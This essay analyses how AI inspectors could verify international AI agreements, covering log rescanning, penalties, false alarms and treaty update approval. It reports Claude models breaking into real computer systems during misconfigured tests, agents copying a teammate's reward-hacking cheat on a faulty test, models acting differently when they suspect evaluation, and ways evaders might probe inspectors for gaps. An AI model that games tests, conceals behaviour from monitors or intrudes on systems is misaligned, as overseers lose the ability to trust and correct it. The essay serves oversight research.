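A virus scanner usually has to judge a file before the file runs, but an AI inspector that keeps records can recheck them after each update. It may still find a violation next year that it missed this year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes giving a trusted verifier access to stored logs of what AI systems do when they help develop chips or AI algorithms. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture the traffic of a group of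 AI chips for later checking.

Searching old records can uncover past incidents, but it can also miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

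Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan picked out the 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A first stage that needs little compute makes it practical to re-examine very large archives. The first search had missed the fourth incident because it didn't include the relevant records, so a better detector alone would not have found it. Whoever keeps such an archive for an inspector would have to make sure it is complete, which is harder when the inspected party supplies the records.

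Late discovery deters a party only if it still costs something. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a publication on security policy, proposes that parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. A party that weighs only its own interests will break a rule if

gain from the violation > chance of eventual discovery × penalty

If the penalty is five times the gain, a 20% chance of discovery makes the violation unprofitable. A spammer loses almost nothing when a filter blocks a message, so a filter is useful only if it works immediately. Records and penalties together therefore reduce how often an AI inspector needs updating, perhaps more than any other difference between the two fields.

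They do so only for violations that leave time for a response. The draft treaty's premise is that nobody can be allowed to create a superintelligence even once, and a penalty afterwards would be useless. Inspectors therefore have to close the gap before such a violation is complete.

Penalties also make false positives more serious, so each update needs more testing and takes longer to release. Rahman and Tajdari report a false positive rate of 3.06% for their classifier on undisguised work. At that rate, an inspector that judged every half-minute separately would raise about 88 false alarms a day for a chip doing only permitted work. Combining many readings would reduce that number, but an accusation against a government needs far better evidence than a warning on a laptop.

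The auditor-in-a-box proposal would let a flagged party submit evidence to clear itself. The proposal argues that the inspector can therefore be more sensitive. That seems right if appeals are quick, but a dishonest party could use them to learn what the inspector accepts. The proposal therefore includes a public list of appeals, which would expose a party that keeps trying until something works, but not one that runs its tests on a private copy of the model.

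### AI agents that copy a successful cheat

An inspector may also have to check AI agents, and knowledge of a gap can spread quickly from the agent that finds it to the rest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Each was told not to cheat, and to give up and explain if it could not complete the task.

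When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they saw in a shared record that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In terms of the evasion formula, once the first agent has spent time finding the gap, the others need hardly any time to find it.

Correcting the mistake afterwards helped only partly. When agents saw a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. An operator who closes a gap may also have to remove the successful cheat from wherever other agents can read it, though Vaid has not tested whether that works.

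After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the check had accepted the cheat, but 82% cheated if the record showed that it had. Inspectors of AI agents therefore need faster updates, because a correction works much better before the first wrong approval than after it.

These agents copied a forbidden shortcut that was in plain view. They were not trying to deceive an inspector, so the results may not carry over to agents that are. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most of them used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A party's choice of model may therefore matter as much as how fast the inspector changes.

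More frequent updates are also little help if an agent behaves well only during inspections. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that AI systems are losing some of the properties that make them possible to monitor, and models now often suspect that they are being tested. cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic judged such a suspicion to have shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much to trust a clean inspection.

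### Getting each update approved

Antivirus companies can add a new signature without malware writers' approval, but the auditor-in-a-box design requires both parties to sign the exact program and questions, so neither can change them alone. This protects the inspected party from quiet changes to what the inspector looks for, but it also lets an evader delay a needed update.

Suppose an evader needs 30 days to find a gap and the defender can write a correction in one day. If the correction takes effect at once, a gap is open 3% of the time. If the evader must approve the correction first and takes another 30 days to do so, a gap is open 51% of the time. The share could be even higher, because the evader can study the correction during those 30 days. If that is enough time to find a way around it, the next gap is ready before the update takes effect, and a gap is always open.

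Under the draft treaty, a technical body would choose and update the inspection methods, but each member of the executive council, initially the United States and China, could veto its decisions. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body could immediately change the limits on training runs, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. This power would not cover the inspection methods, where an evader would find a gap.

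Another article of the draft creates a stronger incentive. If the technical body finds that its methods can no longer show that chips are free of prohibited work, the owners must switch the chips off. A country that blocks an update might therefore lose the use of its own chips. This is a good way to discourage delay, although a country that vetoes the update would presumably try to veto the finding too.

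States could avoid some of this by each running their own inspector. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, found that in treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time. With its own inspector, each side could improve its detector without asking the other, as long as it needed no new access. But the other side would be less sure what the detector was collecting.

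Human inspectors can also change their questions without new software. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors in each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to logs, code and messages. AI agents would search this material for possible violations. Inspectors who can also question staff and walk through a data centre depend less on any one detector, so they can tolerate slower updates. But the proposal would let them use the company's own AI agents, and the company would then control how those agents are updated.

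*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that researchers have yet to examine many implementation questions in detail. One that should be answered before an agreement takes effect is how to approve an urgent correction. The parties could approve a procedure in advance instead of voting on every change. For example, a new version might take effect within a day if it raised no false alarms on stored records of permitted work. This would catch some faulty updates and give the evader less time to study the correction, but both parties would have to trust whoever wrote it. Routine updates could still go through full approval every three months, since the drift formula predicts that updating quarterly instead of monthly would lower the F1 score by less than 0.03.
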